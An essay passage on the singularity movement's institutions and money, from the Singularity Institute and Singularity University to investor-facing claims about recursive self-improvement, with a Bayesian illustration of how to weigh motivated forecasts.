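Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring the singularity about sooner. Within a year he began to worry that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making AI safe. Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, describes the early institute as essentially an email list whose members were intensely anxious and excited. From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit and called it "a revival meeting for the faithful", though the program included a skeptic, Horgan himself. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

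Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Geraci reports that the university used Kurzweil's books as textbooks and received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Executives and investors paid up to $25,000 for a course, according to Scientific American. Kurzweil also sold books, lectures and health supplements, and Horgan wondered whether he still believed his own predictions. Congress had earlier invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology research bill that became law in 2003.

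Far more money now depends on such forecasts. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* (2026) links the excitement about generative AI to the investments of executives, policymakers, military leaders and university presidents. Anthropic has told investors that recursive self-improvement is central to its future, so people who believe in recursive self-improvement have more reason to buy the company's shares. The executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun were also advertising their own industry. Organizations that warn of superintelligence raise donations from people who share their fear.

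Critics also have reputations at stake. Gray is known for attacking utopias, and White, in *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray*, calls him "a relentless critic". Horgan had written a book about how the mind resists explanation before he dismissed Kurzweil's plan to reverse engineer the brain, so it would embarrass Horgan if that plan succeeded quickly.

Such interests are a reason to give less weight to what people say. Suppose a company had a 90% chance of announcing that the singularity had begun if it had, and an 80% chance if it had not. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to only about 11%. The announcement is very weak evidence, but the company's motive does not make the claim less likely than it was before.

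Motives matter much less when outsiders can check the result. Drug companies profit from favourable findings, so regulators demand controlled trials rather than assume that the drugs don't work. Armstrong's volunteers provided a similar check on Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions.
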